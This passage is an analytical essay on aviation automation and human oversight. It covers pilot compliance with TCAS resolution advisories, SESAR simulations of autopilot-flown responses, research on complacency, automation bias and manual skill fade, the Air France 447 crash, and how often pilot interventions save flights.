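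An autopilot flying the resolution advisory might have prevented the Überlingen collision, because the Tupolev would have climbed unless its crew intervened. But the crew might have disconnected the autopilot to obey the controller. Automatic responses protect more reliably against a slow or confused crew than against one that has deliberately chosen a different manoeuvre.

### Is seeing the other aircraft a good reason?

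Pilots who can see the other aircraft may have information that TCAS lacks. For example, they may have heard the controller clear it to land on a parallel runway, while TCAS only projects its current path. In the survey, 46% of the RAs that crews did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed, which fits this explanation. In the United States, crews may decline an RA if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear.

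ICAO's stricter rules require crews to follow the RA at once, even in clear weather, unless doing so would endanger their own aircraft. A pilot has little time to check that the aircraft outside is the one on the display, or to judge where it is going.

In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a BAe 125 business jet was descending to land when TCAS instructed its crew to climb. The crew had seen a small Cessna ahead and continued down, without realising that the Cessna was descending too. Thirteen seconds later, TCAS reversed its instruction. The aircraft passed at the same height, about 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had followed the first instruction, the aircraft would have been more than 250 feet apart vertically.

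When one crew doesn't follow an RA, the other crew can also be forced to reverse their manoeuvre. In November 2011, the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 did not respond to a climb RA and kept descending towards a Thomas Cook 757, whose crew had followed their own RA to descend. TCAS then changed the Thomas Cook crew's RA from descend to climb. The Finnair crew said they had kept the other aircraft in sight throughout.

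Incident reports leave out the flights, possibly many, on which pilots saw the other aircraft, declined an RA and passed without difficulty. But following an unneeded RA usually does little harm, while misjudging the other aircraft's path can be fatal. So seeing the other aircraft is a weak reason to refuse an RA, at least when its crew may also be manoeuvring. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, also tells pilots always to follow an RA. FlightGlobal reported that IFALPA and IFATCA, the controllers' federation, called the trend of non-compliance "alarming".

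Michalski and Drozdowski also found weak responses above 29,000 feet, where they expect pilots to see the other aircraft less often, so visual contact does not explain all of the poor responses either. Surprise, lack of practice and reluctance to leave an assigned altitude are plausible causes, but the study did not investigate the reasons.

### How much an autopilot could improve

Airbus's answer is to let the autopilot fly the RA. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from Europe's air traffic research programme, SESAR, simulated in 2011 what would happen if other aircraft could do the same. Airbus was one of the partners that approved the report.

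The researchers simulated many close encounters and calculated a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with a safety system divided by the risk without it. In the reference case, they assumed that 20% of pilots did not respond to their RAs (30% below about 5,000 feet and 10% above) and that the rest flew them by hand after the standard five-second delay. The risk ratio was 32.3%, so TCAS removed about two-thirds of the collision risk.

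They then gave every TCAS-equipped aircraft an automatic response and varied how quickly it acted. In one set of simulations, the pilots who would normally have ignored the RA still opted out. In the other, every aircraft followed every RA. With an acceleration of 0.25g, the risk ratios were:

| Delay before the autopilot responds | Usual non-responders opt out | All RAs followed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
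| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

If there would be 1,000 collisions without TCAS, pilots flying RAs by hand would reduce that to 323. An autopilot with a four-second delay would reduce it to 309 if the pilots who usually don't respond to RAs opted out, and to 125 if nobody did. With no opt-outs, the autopilot would prevent 198 more collisions than pilots flying by hand, about 14 because it flies the manoeuvre faster and more accurately and 184 because more RAs would be followed.

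Response speed matters somewhat more once everyone complies. Cutting the delay from five seconds to four then prevents another 30 collisions. Even so, an autopilot that takes seven seconds but always responds does much better than pilots who take five seconds and ignore a fifth of their resolution advisories (RAs).

A slow autopilot can increase collision risk if pilots opt out as often as before. Pilots should respond to the first RA within five seconds, but to any change in it within 2.5 seconds. The simulated autopilot took its full delay every time, including when TCAS strengthened or reversed an instruction. This is why the risk ratio rose to 38.6% with a seven-second delay, and why a five-second autopilot did slightly worse than pilots. SESAR recommended a delay of no more than four seconds. The Airbus system starts its manoeuvre within three to five seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight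 Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, so if it took the full five seconds, it would reduce risk only if compliance improved.

A fast autopilot also allows TCAS to wait longer, much as Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to avoid unnecessary recoveries. SESAR tested a version that issued RAs three seconds later and responded in two seconds. About 7% fewer aircraft received an RA, and the risk ratio was still about 60% lower than in the reference case. In one unusual encounter, however, the delay reduced the vertical separation from 1,200 feet to 50 feet.

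The result depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of pilots do not respond. That looks too high for RAs in general, since later radar data showed about 10%, but it is close to the 18% for airline crews told to climb or descend. The simulation also made the chance of non-response depend only on altitude. Real pilots who decline an RA because they can see the other aircraft probably do so more often when the encounter is safe. If so, their refusals add less risk than SESAR calculated, and an autopilot that prevented them would reduce risk by less.

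The simulation also supports better training, because if pilots followed every RA, they would achieve most of the benefit without giving up any authority. The survey suggests some ways to improve training. Pilots responded better in flight if their simulator instructors had not told them an RA was coming, and only about 30% had practised the rarer RAs that send an aircraft through the other's altitude. But pilots were still responding poorly to climb and descend RAs well over a decade after Überlingen, so training alone may not be enough.

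### The missing data on automatic responses

SESAR's best results assume that crews never intervene, but crews can disconnect the autopilot. The European radar study cannot show how well the autopilot function works in practice, because it does not separate aircraft that have the function from those that do not.

Comparing aircraft types does not help much either. By Method B, A320-family crews correctly followed 61% of RAs after eight seconds, compared with 54% for Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 crews. With samples of 272 and 126, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most A320-family aircraft were also flying without the function switched on, so the comparison would be a poor test of it even with more data.

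The autopilot also has to be on when the resolution advisory (RA) begins. In the survey, pilots said automation alone was flying the aircraft in 70% of the RAs they followed but only 59% of those they did not. Fitting the function to every aircraft would therefore make no difference to a large share of the RAs that pilots now don't follow, unless crews also kept the autopilot on more often. IFATCA advises pilots whose aircraft have the function to leave the autopilot connected and monitor the manoeuvre closely.

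The industry may already have newer data. IATA planned to add Method B to its flight-data dashboard for participating airlines in 2025. IATA's *SIRM Insights* (2025) describes an analysis of TCAS events from April 2022 to March 2024, but it gives no compliance rates and notes that too few airlines had contributed data. The most useful next step would be to publish Method B results and the separation achieved, with separate figures for RAs flown by hand and those flown by the autopilot.

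There is no comparable public evidence on terrain and stall warnings. Ground radar receives RAs but not these warnings, so researchers would need the aircraft's own flight data, which airlines rarely release. The TCAS results may not apply to these warnings. Terrain, unlike another aircraft, cannot move out of the way, and pilots who hear "pull up" may be less inclined to trust their own judgment than pilots who can see another aircraft.

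## Can pilots supervise automation that rarely fails?

A resolution advisory (RA) gives pilots a signal to respond to, but a pilot supervising an autopilot may have to notice a fault without any alarm, after years of flights on which the autopilot worked. The value of an override depends on how well pilots notice such faults, which the override model represents as the share of the machine's errors that pilots correct.

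### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the hard parts of an operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

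Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, but after a long period of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and then cannot easily tell whether the resulting swings come from the fault or from their own inputs.

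Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has to act without that preparation.

Automation is also hard to monitor. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Rare faults therefore need an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Automation can also mask a growing fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747 that rolled over in 1985.

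Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Other people's studies, mostly outside aviation, supported this argument. But Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, judged in a 2017 review also called *Ironies of Automation* that the problems were still unresolved.

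Bainbridge's argument covers three effects that people often group together as complacency. Pilots may look at the automation less, understand less of what it is doing, and lose the skill to fly without it. Even if an alarm regains a pilot's attention, it cannot restore a lost skill.

### Looking less often

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty volunteers, who were not pilots, flew a simple simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand. An automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch any it missed.

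The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. In each ten-minute block, the system caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at the high level and nine at the low level.

After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system's reliability kept changing. Even a constantly poor system made people less watchful, so high reliability alone does not explain the result. Workload also mattered, because when volunteers had nothing to do but monitor, they caught nearly all the failures, whatever the system's reliability.

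Even the better system missed 12 malfunctions an hour, far more than any airliner's automation would. If an airliner's automation failed without an alarm once in 1,000 flight hours, such failures would be 12,000 times rarer than in the experiment, and a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet one about every 15 months. Airline pilots might do better than the volunteers because they have training, a colleague and much more at stake, or worse because they have much longer to get used to a system that works.

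The effect of workload does match what happens in real cockpits. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study of 143 incidents reported to a US database between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades.

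People also differ in how prone they are to complacency. In another experiment that Gawron describes, 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then supervised an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Those who scored above the median for complacency monitored it less well. But students' answers to questions about everyday machines, such as cash dispensers, are a weak basis for selecting pilots.

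### When looking away is sensible

A pilot can reasonably check a reliable system less often, because attention is limited and each look at the autopilot takes time away from the weather, the radio or other aircraft. To show that pilots are complacent, researchers have to show that the pilots check less often than they should.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to work out that rate for the kind of simulation Parasuraman's team used. The paper applied its model to earlier experimental data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but that they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor performance, their efficiency should have fallen.

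A simple calculation shows what the right rate depends on. Suppose a pilot checks a system every *T* seconds, each check costs *c*, failures occur at a rate of *λ* per second, and each second of an unnoticed failure does harm *h*. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds on average, so:

cost per second = c ÷ T + λhT ÷ 2

The combined loss from checking and from unnoticed failures is lowest when the pilot checks at intervals of T = √(2c ÷ λh), where c is the attention each check takes, λ is the failure rate, and h is the harm from each second of unnoticed failure. If a check takes two seconds of attention, the system fails once in 10 hours, and a second of unnoticed failure is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds of attention, the pilot should check every 12 seconds. If the system were 100 times more reliable, failing once in 1,000 hours, the best interval would be ten times longer, or two minutes.

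This assumes that harm builds up steadily. Some failures have a deadline, such as 20 seconds before the aircraft hits the ground. A pilot who checks every two minutes would catch only one in six of these failures in time. The best strategy is to check every 20 seconds, or to fit an alarm instead of relying on checks. If checking is worthwhile at all, the right interval depends on the deadline, not on how often the system fails. That may be why the sampling model gave the same best strategy at every level of reliability.

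So pilots can use their attention sensibly and still miss most of the failures that quickly become fatal. Urging them to concentrate harder would not fix this. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people, but pilots only need to notice a failure in time to respond.

### Believing the machine

Automation bias can affect even attentive pilots, because the machine draws their attention to the wrong thing or leaves them thinking that nothing is wrong.

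The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the best-known experiments on this question. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and planted several automation failures in a short session. The pilots missed roughly half of the failures that the automation did not announce, such as a heading or altitude that had not loaded correctly.

The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indications remained normal. All 21 pilots who received the message shut down the engine. Many had said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

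The study used real pilots, so it is more relevant to airliners than most. But each pilot flew alone, in a simulator, with far more failures than an airliner would have. Wrongly shutting down an engine that may be on fire is also often safer than wrongly leaving it running, if the aircraft can fly on the other one. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who "remembers" confirming a warning has no reason to reconsider it.

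In a related experiment with students, published in 1999, people without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events. People with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them, even though the instruments showed both groups the information they needed. Those with the aid had in effect used it instead of the instruments.

Victor Riley, another human-factors researcher, studied whether people stop relying on automation when it fails. Gawron describes an experiment in which students kept a marker on target while sorting characters into letters and numbers. They could hand the sorting to a computer that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of them used the computer in normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, and use did not fall after the computer failed. In a follow-up experiment, a third of the pilots tested kept using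 the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

Sorting characters is very different from flying, and no airliner would carry a computer that is wrong one time in ten. Still, the pilots' persistence suggests that people do not always take a task back after seeing the automation fail. The students do not fit the usual picture either, because most of them did not use the automation at all.

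### Understanding less

A pilot can look at every display and still not know what the aircraft is doing. Strauch cites an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated version. Someone at the controls can feel when the system stops responding as expected.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to look for this effect. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by how much of the task the machine did, then compared that ranking with people's performance using Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance.

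| What the experiments measured | Average tau | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation therefore improved performance while it worked but made performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The effect was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this change, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90.

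Slides from NASA illustrate the same distinction between a collision-avoidance aid that shows nearby traffic, or only the aircraft most likely to be a threat, and one that chooses a manoeuvre and commands "climb, climb". By this measure, a TCAS traffic advisory is less likely than a resolution advisory to leave pilots unable to cope alone. But a resolution advisory is much more useful when there are only seconds to act.

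The evidence is limited. The −0.90 comes from six experiments at most. It is a tau, which shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so it cannot show how many more crashes a design would cause. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts such as pilots or controllers. The experiments also lasted a few hours, and the automation had to fail within that time, which airliner automation rarely does.

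Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect in expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. They also doubt that simple laboratory tasks can predict performance in complex work at all, because they see complex systems as different in kind from simple ones. In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the experiment had found no effect but argued that it had not properly tested for one.

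An airline cockpit resembles the second setting more than the first. Its crews are experts who know their equipment and have practised many of its failures. The meta-analysis is good evidence that automation can leave people less able to take over, but it doesn't reliably show how much this affects airline crews.

### Losing the skill to fly by hand

Pilots who rarely fly by hand may keep some skills and lose others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, taking away different amounts of automation. According to the summary in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), the pilots could still move the controls well enough but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight needs, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

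This differs from Bainbridge's emphasis on the fine timing of hand movements. It means an airline could check how smoothly its pilots fly an approach and still miss the more serious loss.

Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Some of that link could arise because pilots who are already good at flying by hand do it more often. The random selection makes the sample more representative than a group of volunteers.

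These two studies are easier to apply to airliners than most complacency experiments because they involved real pilots and measured manual flying directly, so they did not depend on unrealistically frequent failures. Neither followed the same pilots over the years to see how fast their skills faded.

Many pilots also believe they are losing skill. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline. Of the 105 who answered an open question about automation, a third raised the decline of traditional flying skills as a significant issue. One wrote, "As I hand-fly less, I become more dependent on the automation." Yet 85% of the whole sample said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Pilots may be exaggerating how much they fly by hand, or modern airline flights may offer few chances to do it.

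Medicine offers similar evidence. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

Gan and Gan also modelled why an organisation might let such skills fade. The better an automated checker works, the less an organisation gains from keeping its people in practice. In one illustration, the best checker raised detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it was working. But the organisation stopped routine practice, and when the checker first failed, staff caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with the 75% they would have caught if the organisation had used the weakest checker.

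These numbers are invented, but they show that a loss of skill can be acceptable. If the detection rates stayed the same, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. Airliner automation fails far less often than that. The average is less reassuring if the errors missed during a failure are the ones that destroy aircraft.

### Air France flight 447

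On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings disagreed. The autopilot therefore disconnected, and the flight control computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall.

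The aircraft was still in steady flight, and the pilots needed only to keep its pitch and thrust roughly constant. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded, at one stage continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilot mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft stalled and hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

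An alarm announced the disconnection at once, so a failure to watch the automation does not explain this accident. The much bigger problem was that the pilots did not recognise the stall, and the warning system made it harder to recognise. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed rose and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to make sense of an emergency already well under way.

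Skill was also a problem. The French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Decades of experience on less automated aircraft might not have taught them these skills either, since airliners have long cruised on autopilot. Still, the outcome was not inevitable, because other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control.

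The accident fits Bainbridge's description of a sudden takeover better than the idea of a complacent pilot, because the automation handed a problem it could not solve to people who had hardly ever practised solving it. The time a resting pilot needs to catch up also matters for proposals, examined in a European study, to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise.

### Problems that pilots report

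Most lapses in supervision have much less serious results. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) analysed 496 first-hand reports that pilots sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 2017 and 2024. Pilots described breaking altitude or airspace restrictions, making low or unstable approaches, setting off terrain alerts and programming the flight management system wrongly. Hörhager also found cases of distraction, dependence on the autopilot and loss of skill.

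The reports show that these problems still occur outside the laboratory on current aircraft, but not how common they are. Hörhager chose reports that involved automation, filing is voluntary, and pilots can't report failures they didn't notice. Pilots are also more likely to recognise a wrong altitude than a gradual decline in their own skill.

### Training and practice failures

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument to the remedies. They argue that training, procedures, design and automation can each add to the problem they are meant to solve. The evidence on countermeasures is more encouraging, but no countermeasure works completely.

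In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice from a machine, but no better at noticing problems the machine had missed. People working in pairs did no better than people working alone, so a second pilot will not necessarily catch whatever the first one misses.

Letting people experience automation failures during training seems to make them check automation more carefully than describing the failures does. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not as thoroughly as they should have. The participants were not pilots, and the experiment could not show whether the effect would last through months without a failure.

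Airlines can run such failures in a simulator without endangering anyone, but causing them in flight would be harder to justify. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would make operators distrust it, and an operator who distrusts a good machine may override it when it is right. Even in a simulator, instructors cannot programme a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

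Skills also fade between training sessions. If a pilot lost 10% of their remaining skill each month, about 53% would be left after six months. An airline could hold shorter, more frequent sessions, particularly for the thinking skills that Casner's pilots had lost.

### Sharing the work differently

Another approach is to give pilots some of the work back. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe adaptive automation, which moves tasks between pilot and machine during a flight. This is meant to keep the pilot involved while preserving the benefits of automation.

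In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a short period of manual monitoring helps people catch automation failures, using a simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments. All participants began by supervising an automated engine monitor, and they missed many of its failures. Some then did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose task had stayed automated. This is one of the clearest successes against complacency, although the experiment measured the benefit only over minutes.

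A person who takes a task back may do it worse than the machine would, and changing control in a busy period can itself cause mistakes. Bainbridge also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. An airline would benefit more from handing tasks back in quiet periods, when pilots have attention to spare.

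Some of the pilots Bhana surveyed already do something similar. They choose simpler autopilot modes that need more input, fly with some aids switched off, or say each mode change aloud so that both pilots check it. One treated the automation "like a bad copilot". Bhana judged these habits strong, but the survey did not measure whether pilots who used them caught more failures.

Regulators have encouraged manual flying for the same reason. According to Gan and Gan, the FAA urged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in training and normal flights, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether the advice had led pilots to do so more often.

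US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in their aircraft type within the past 90 days. A pilot can meet that rule with very little manual flying and none at high altitude, where the Air France crew needed it. The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To stay active, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and they must practise specified emergencies every year. But the shift requirement measures time on the job, which is a poor substitute for practice if automation does most of the work.

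### Machines that watch the pilot

Some Boeing airliners monitor how long it has been since the crew last touched certain controls. After too long, they display a message, followed by louder alerts if nobody responds. This can wake a sleeping crew, but it cannot detect whether an awake pilot understands what the aircraft is doing. Bainbridge noticed the same weakness in the older method of having operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals, since people could record the numbers without taking them in.

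Cameras and brain sensors could measure attention more directly. In Missy Cummings's driving experiment, brain activity fell after about 20 minutes on average, which suggests that a sensitive monitor might sound an alarm on almost every long flight. Pilots would soon treat it as a nuisance. The monitor would be more useful if it stayed quiet during a safe cruise and prompted the crew only before a demanding phase, such as the descent.

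Designers can also have the automation monitored automatically, so that pilots don't have to check it routinely. When a failure needs a quick response, this works much better than asking the crew to check more often. Bainbridge recommended alarms for any rare event that someone must notice quickly, and even "alarms on alarms" where necessary. She also wanted automation to fail obviously instead of degrading gradually.

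Alarms make it even rarer for a pilot to face a failure without warning. Suppose an autopilot develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 flight hours and an independent alarm misses 1% of those faults. A fault would then occur without warning once in a million hours. A pilot who flew 800 hours a year for 30 years would have about a 2.4% chance of meeting one, while an airline that flew three million hours a year should expect about three annually. Almost no pilot could learn from experience how to handle such a fault, so the few who met one would depend on their simulator practice.

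## How often does a pilot's override save the flight?

Accident statistics cover pilots' errors much more completely than the failures that pilots correct. Investigators may spend years on a pilot's fatal mistake, but when a pilot notices a fault and deals with it, the aircraft usually lands normally and nobody investigates.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

People often claim that human error causes 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. Wisk uses a version of this figure to argue for pilotless air taxis. In 2016, Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that full autonomy would be the safest way to operate, according to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019).

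A common source for the figure is a report for the FAA by Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. They gave the range in their first sentence, citing three earlier papers, two of which reviewed US Navy accidents, and did not measure it themselves. They also wrote that human error was "implicated" in that share of accidents, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused them.

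One study covered 119 accidents at US scheduled airlines from 1990 to 1996. Investigators had named the crew as a factor in all of them, so the study could not show what share of all accidents involved human error. About 61% of the 119 involved a slip in a practised skill, 29% a poor decision, 27% a broken rule and 14% a misperception. Some accidents fell into more than one group. These groups do not separate out cases in which a pilot wrongly overrode a machine.

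An older version of the statistic does come from airline accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) cited Boeing studies that attributed up to 80% of the causes of hull losses to human error. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair. In another article, which covered accidents since 1959, the Foundation attributed 70% to 77% to flight crews and reported that this share had hardly changed in 30 years.

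The share of airline mishaps involving pilot error has not always been so steady. Johns Hopkins researchers found that it fell by 40% between 1983 and 2002, according to *Pilot error declines as factor in airline mishaps* (2007). The overall mishap rate stayed the same, so mishaps without pilot error must have become more common. For example, if 50 of every 100 mishaps involved pilot error at the start, 30 would have involved it at the end, and the number without it would have risen from 50 to 70. A change in the share therefore partly reflects how often mishaps happen without pilot error.

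The result also depends on what researchers count. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, summarise their earlier study of 26 US and 27 Canadian aviation investigations. In the US reports, human error made up 37% of the causes and contributing factors, and organisational problems made up 48%. Human error made up 50% in the Canadian reports.

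These percentages are shares of factors, not of accidents, so they can be much lower than 80% even if most accidents involved human error. An accident with one pilot error and two management failures involves human error, though only a third of its causes were human errors. The US reports listed about 93 factors, so 37% means about 34 human errors in 26 investigations, enough for every investigation to have found at least one.

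The 80% figure is reasonable evidence that human performance matters in most accidents and that better training and cockpit design could prevent some of them. It is not evidence that flights would be safer without pilots. Researchers have no pilotless airline flights to compare, and removing the pilots would remove their corrections as well as their errors. Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace a mistake. A pilot may respond wrongly because a display was confusing or the manufacturer left something out of the manual. Wiegmann and Shappell call identifying the human causes of an accident "a tenuous practice at best".

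### What pilots do on ordinary flights

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald saw that the Allies should armour their aircraft where those returning from combat had the fewest bullet holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Allied analysts had planned to armour the places with the most holes. Holbrook and colleagues use the story to argue that aviation safety researchers have a similar blind spot, because they study the few flights that crash and know little about why the rest succeed.

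The best data on successful flights come from PARC/CAST (2013), a US working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and academics that studied the systems pilots use to manage an aircraft's flight path. The group used records from trained observers who had watched crews on 9,155 normal flights around the world. The observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of the flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned and programmed it.

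The group defines a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins, so the 20% includes minor faults as well as dangerous ones. Holbrook and colleagues later described the figure as the share of flights with malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which is stronger than the original wording.

The working group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, serious events that formal boards investigated but did not class as accidents. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the incidents but a factor in only 15% of the accidents. PARC/CAST treats these incidents as cases where the crew contained the problem. The pattern suggests that crews usually cope with malfunctions, but it does not give a success rate, because the group chose events that involved flight path management and malfunctions were a factor in only about four of the accidents.

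The same review found that pilots made hand-flying errors in more than 60% of the accidents. In about a quarter, the pilots were overconfident in the automation and sometimes reluctant to intervene. Pilots can therefore cause an accident by failing to override a machine as well as by overriding it wrongly.

In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019), NASA's Jon Holbrook used a thought experiment to compare how often human error contributes to accidents with how often pilots manage malfunctions. Of 244 million jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, 388 ended in accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the other flights, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

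The comparison shows how much accident statistics leave out, but pilots saved fewer than 48.8 million flights, because many of the malfunctions would have been harmless even if the crew had ignored them. If just 1 in 157,000 of these flights would have ended in an accident without the crew's intervention, pilots prevented as many accidents as their errors contributed to, but nobody has measured the true proportion.

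Pilots also correct problems before they become serious enough to report. Holbrook's team analysed the flight data from 1,000 flights, in half of which the aircraft was too fast at 1,000 feet. They used an algorithm to find the conditions that usually came before the excess speed, then looked for flights that had those conditions but slowed down in time. On one of these flights the pilot had selected a lower speed early, and on another the pilot had reduced the rate of descent. Excess speed at 1,000 feet rarely leads to a crash, so we can't infer much from these corrections about how many flights pilots save.

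### How many of these problems a machine could have handled

A pilot's intervention is evidence for keeping pilots only if a machine could not have done the same thing. No one appears to have published a count of how many interventions today's automation could have made. The observers' totals do not separate a failed cabin fan from a failed engine, or show what would have happened if the crew had done nothing.

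Automation could probably handle many routine cases. The MD-11 already reconfigures its own systems after many failures, and Garmin Autoland can choose an airport and land there. A fault with a fixed checklist is a good candidate for automation because engineers already know the right response. Failures that nobody anticipated are much harder to automate. PARC/CAST describes cases with no checklist and others in which several failures called for several checklists at once. Some interviewees thought that failures without a procedure were becoming more common as aircraft systems became more interconnected.

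The value of pilots depends on both how dangerous the malfunctions are and how many of them a machine could manage. The table applies some invented rates to Holbrook's 48.8 million flights. It shows how many accidents pilots would have prevented that automation would not:

| Malfunctions that would cause an accident if nothing responded | Automation handles 90% of these | Automation handles 99% of these |
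|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,880 | 488 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 488 | 49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49 | 5 |

In three of the six cases, pilots prevent more accidents than the 310 that involved human error, and in the other three they prevent fewer. Available data do not show which case is closest to reality. The comparison is slightly unfair to pilots, because some of the 310 accidents would have happened without the human error, and pilots deal with many problems besides malfunctions.

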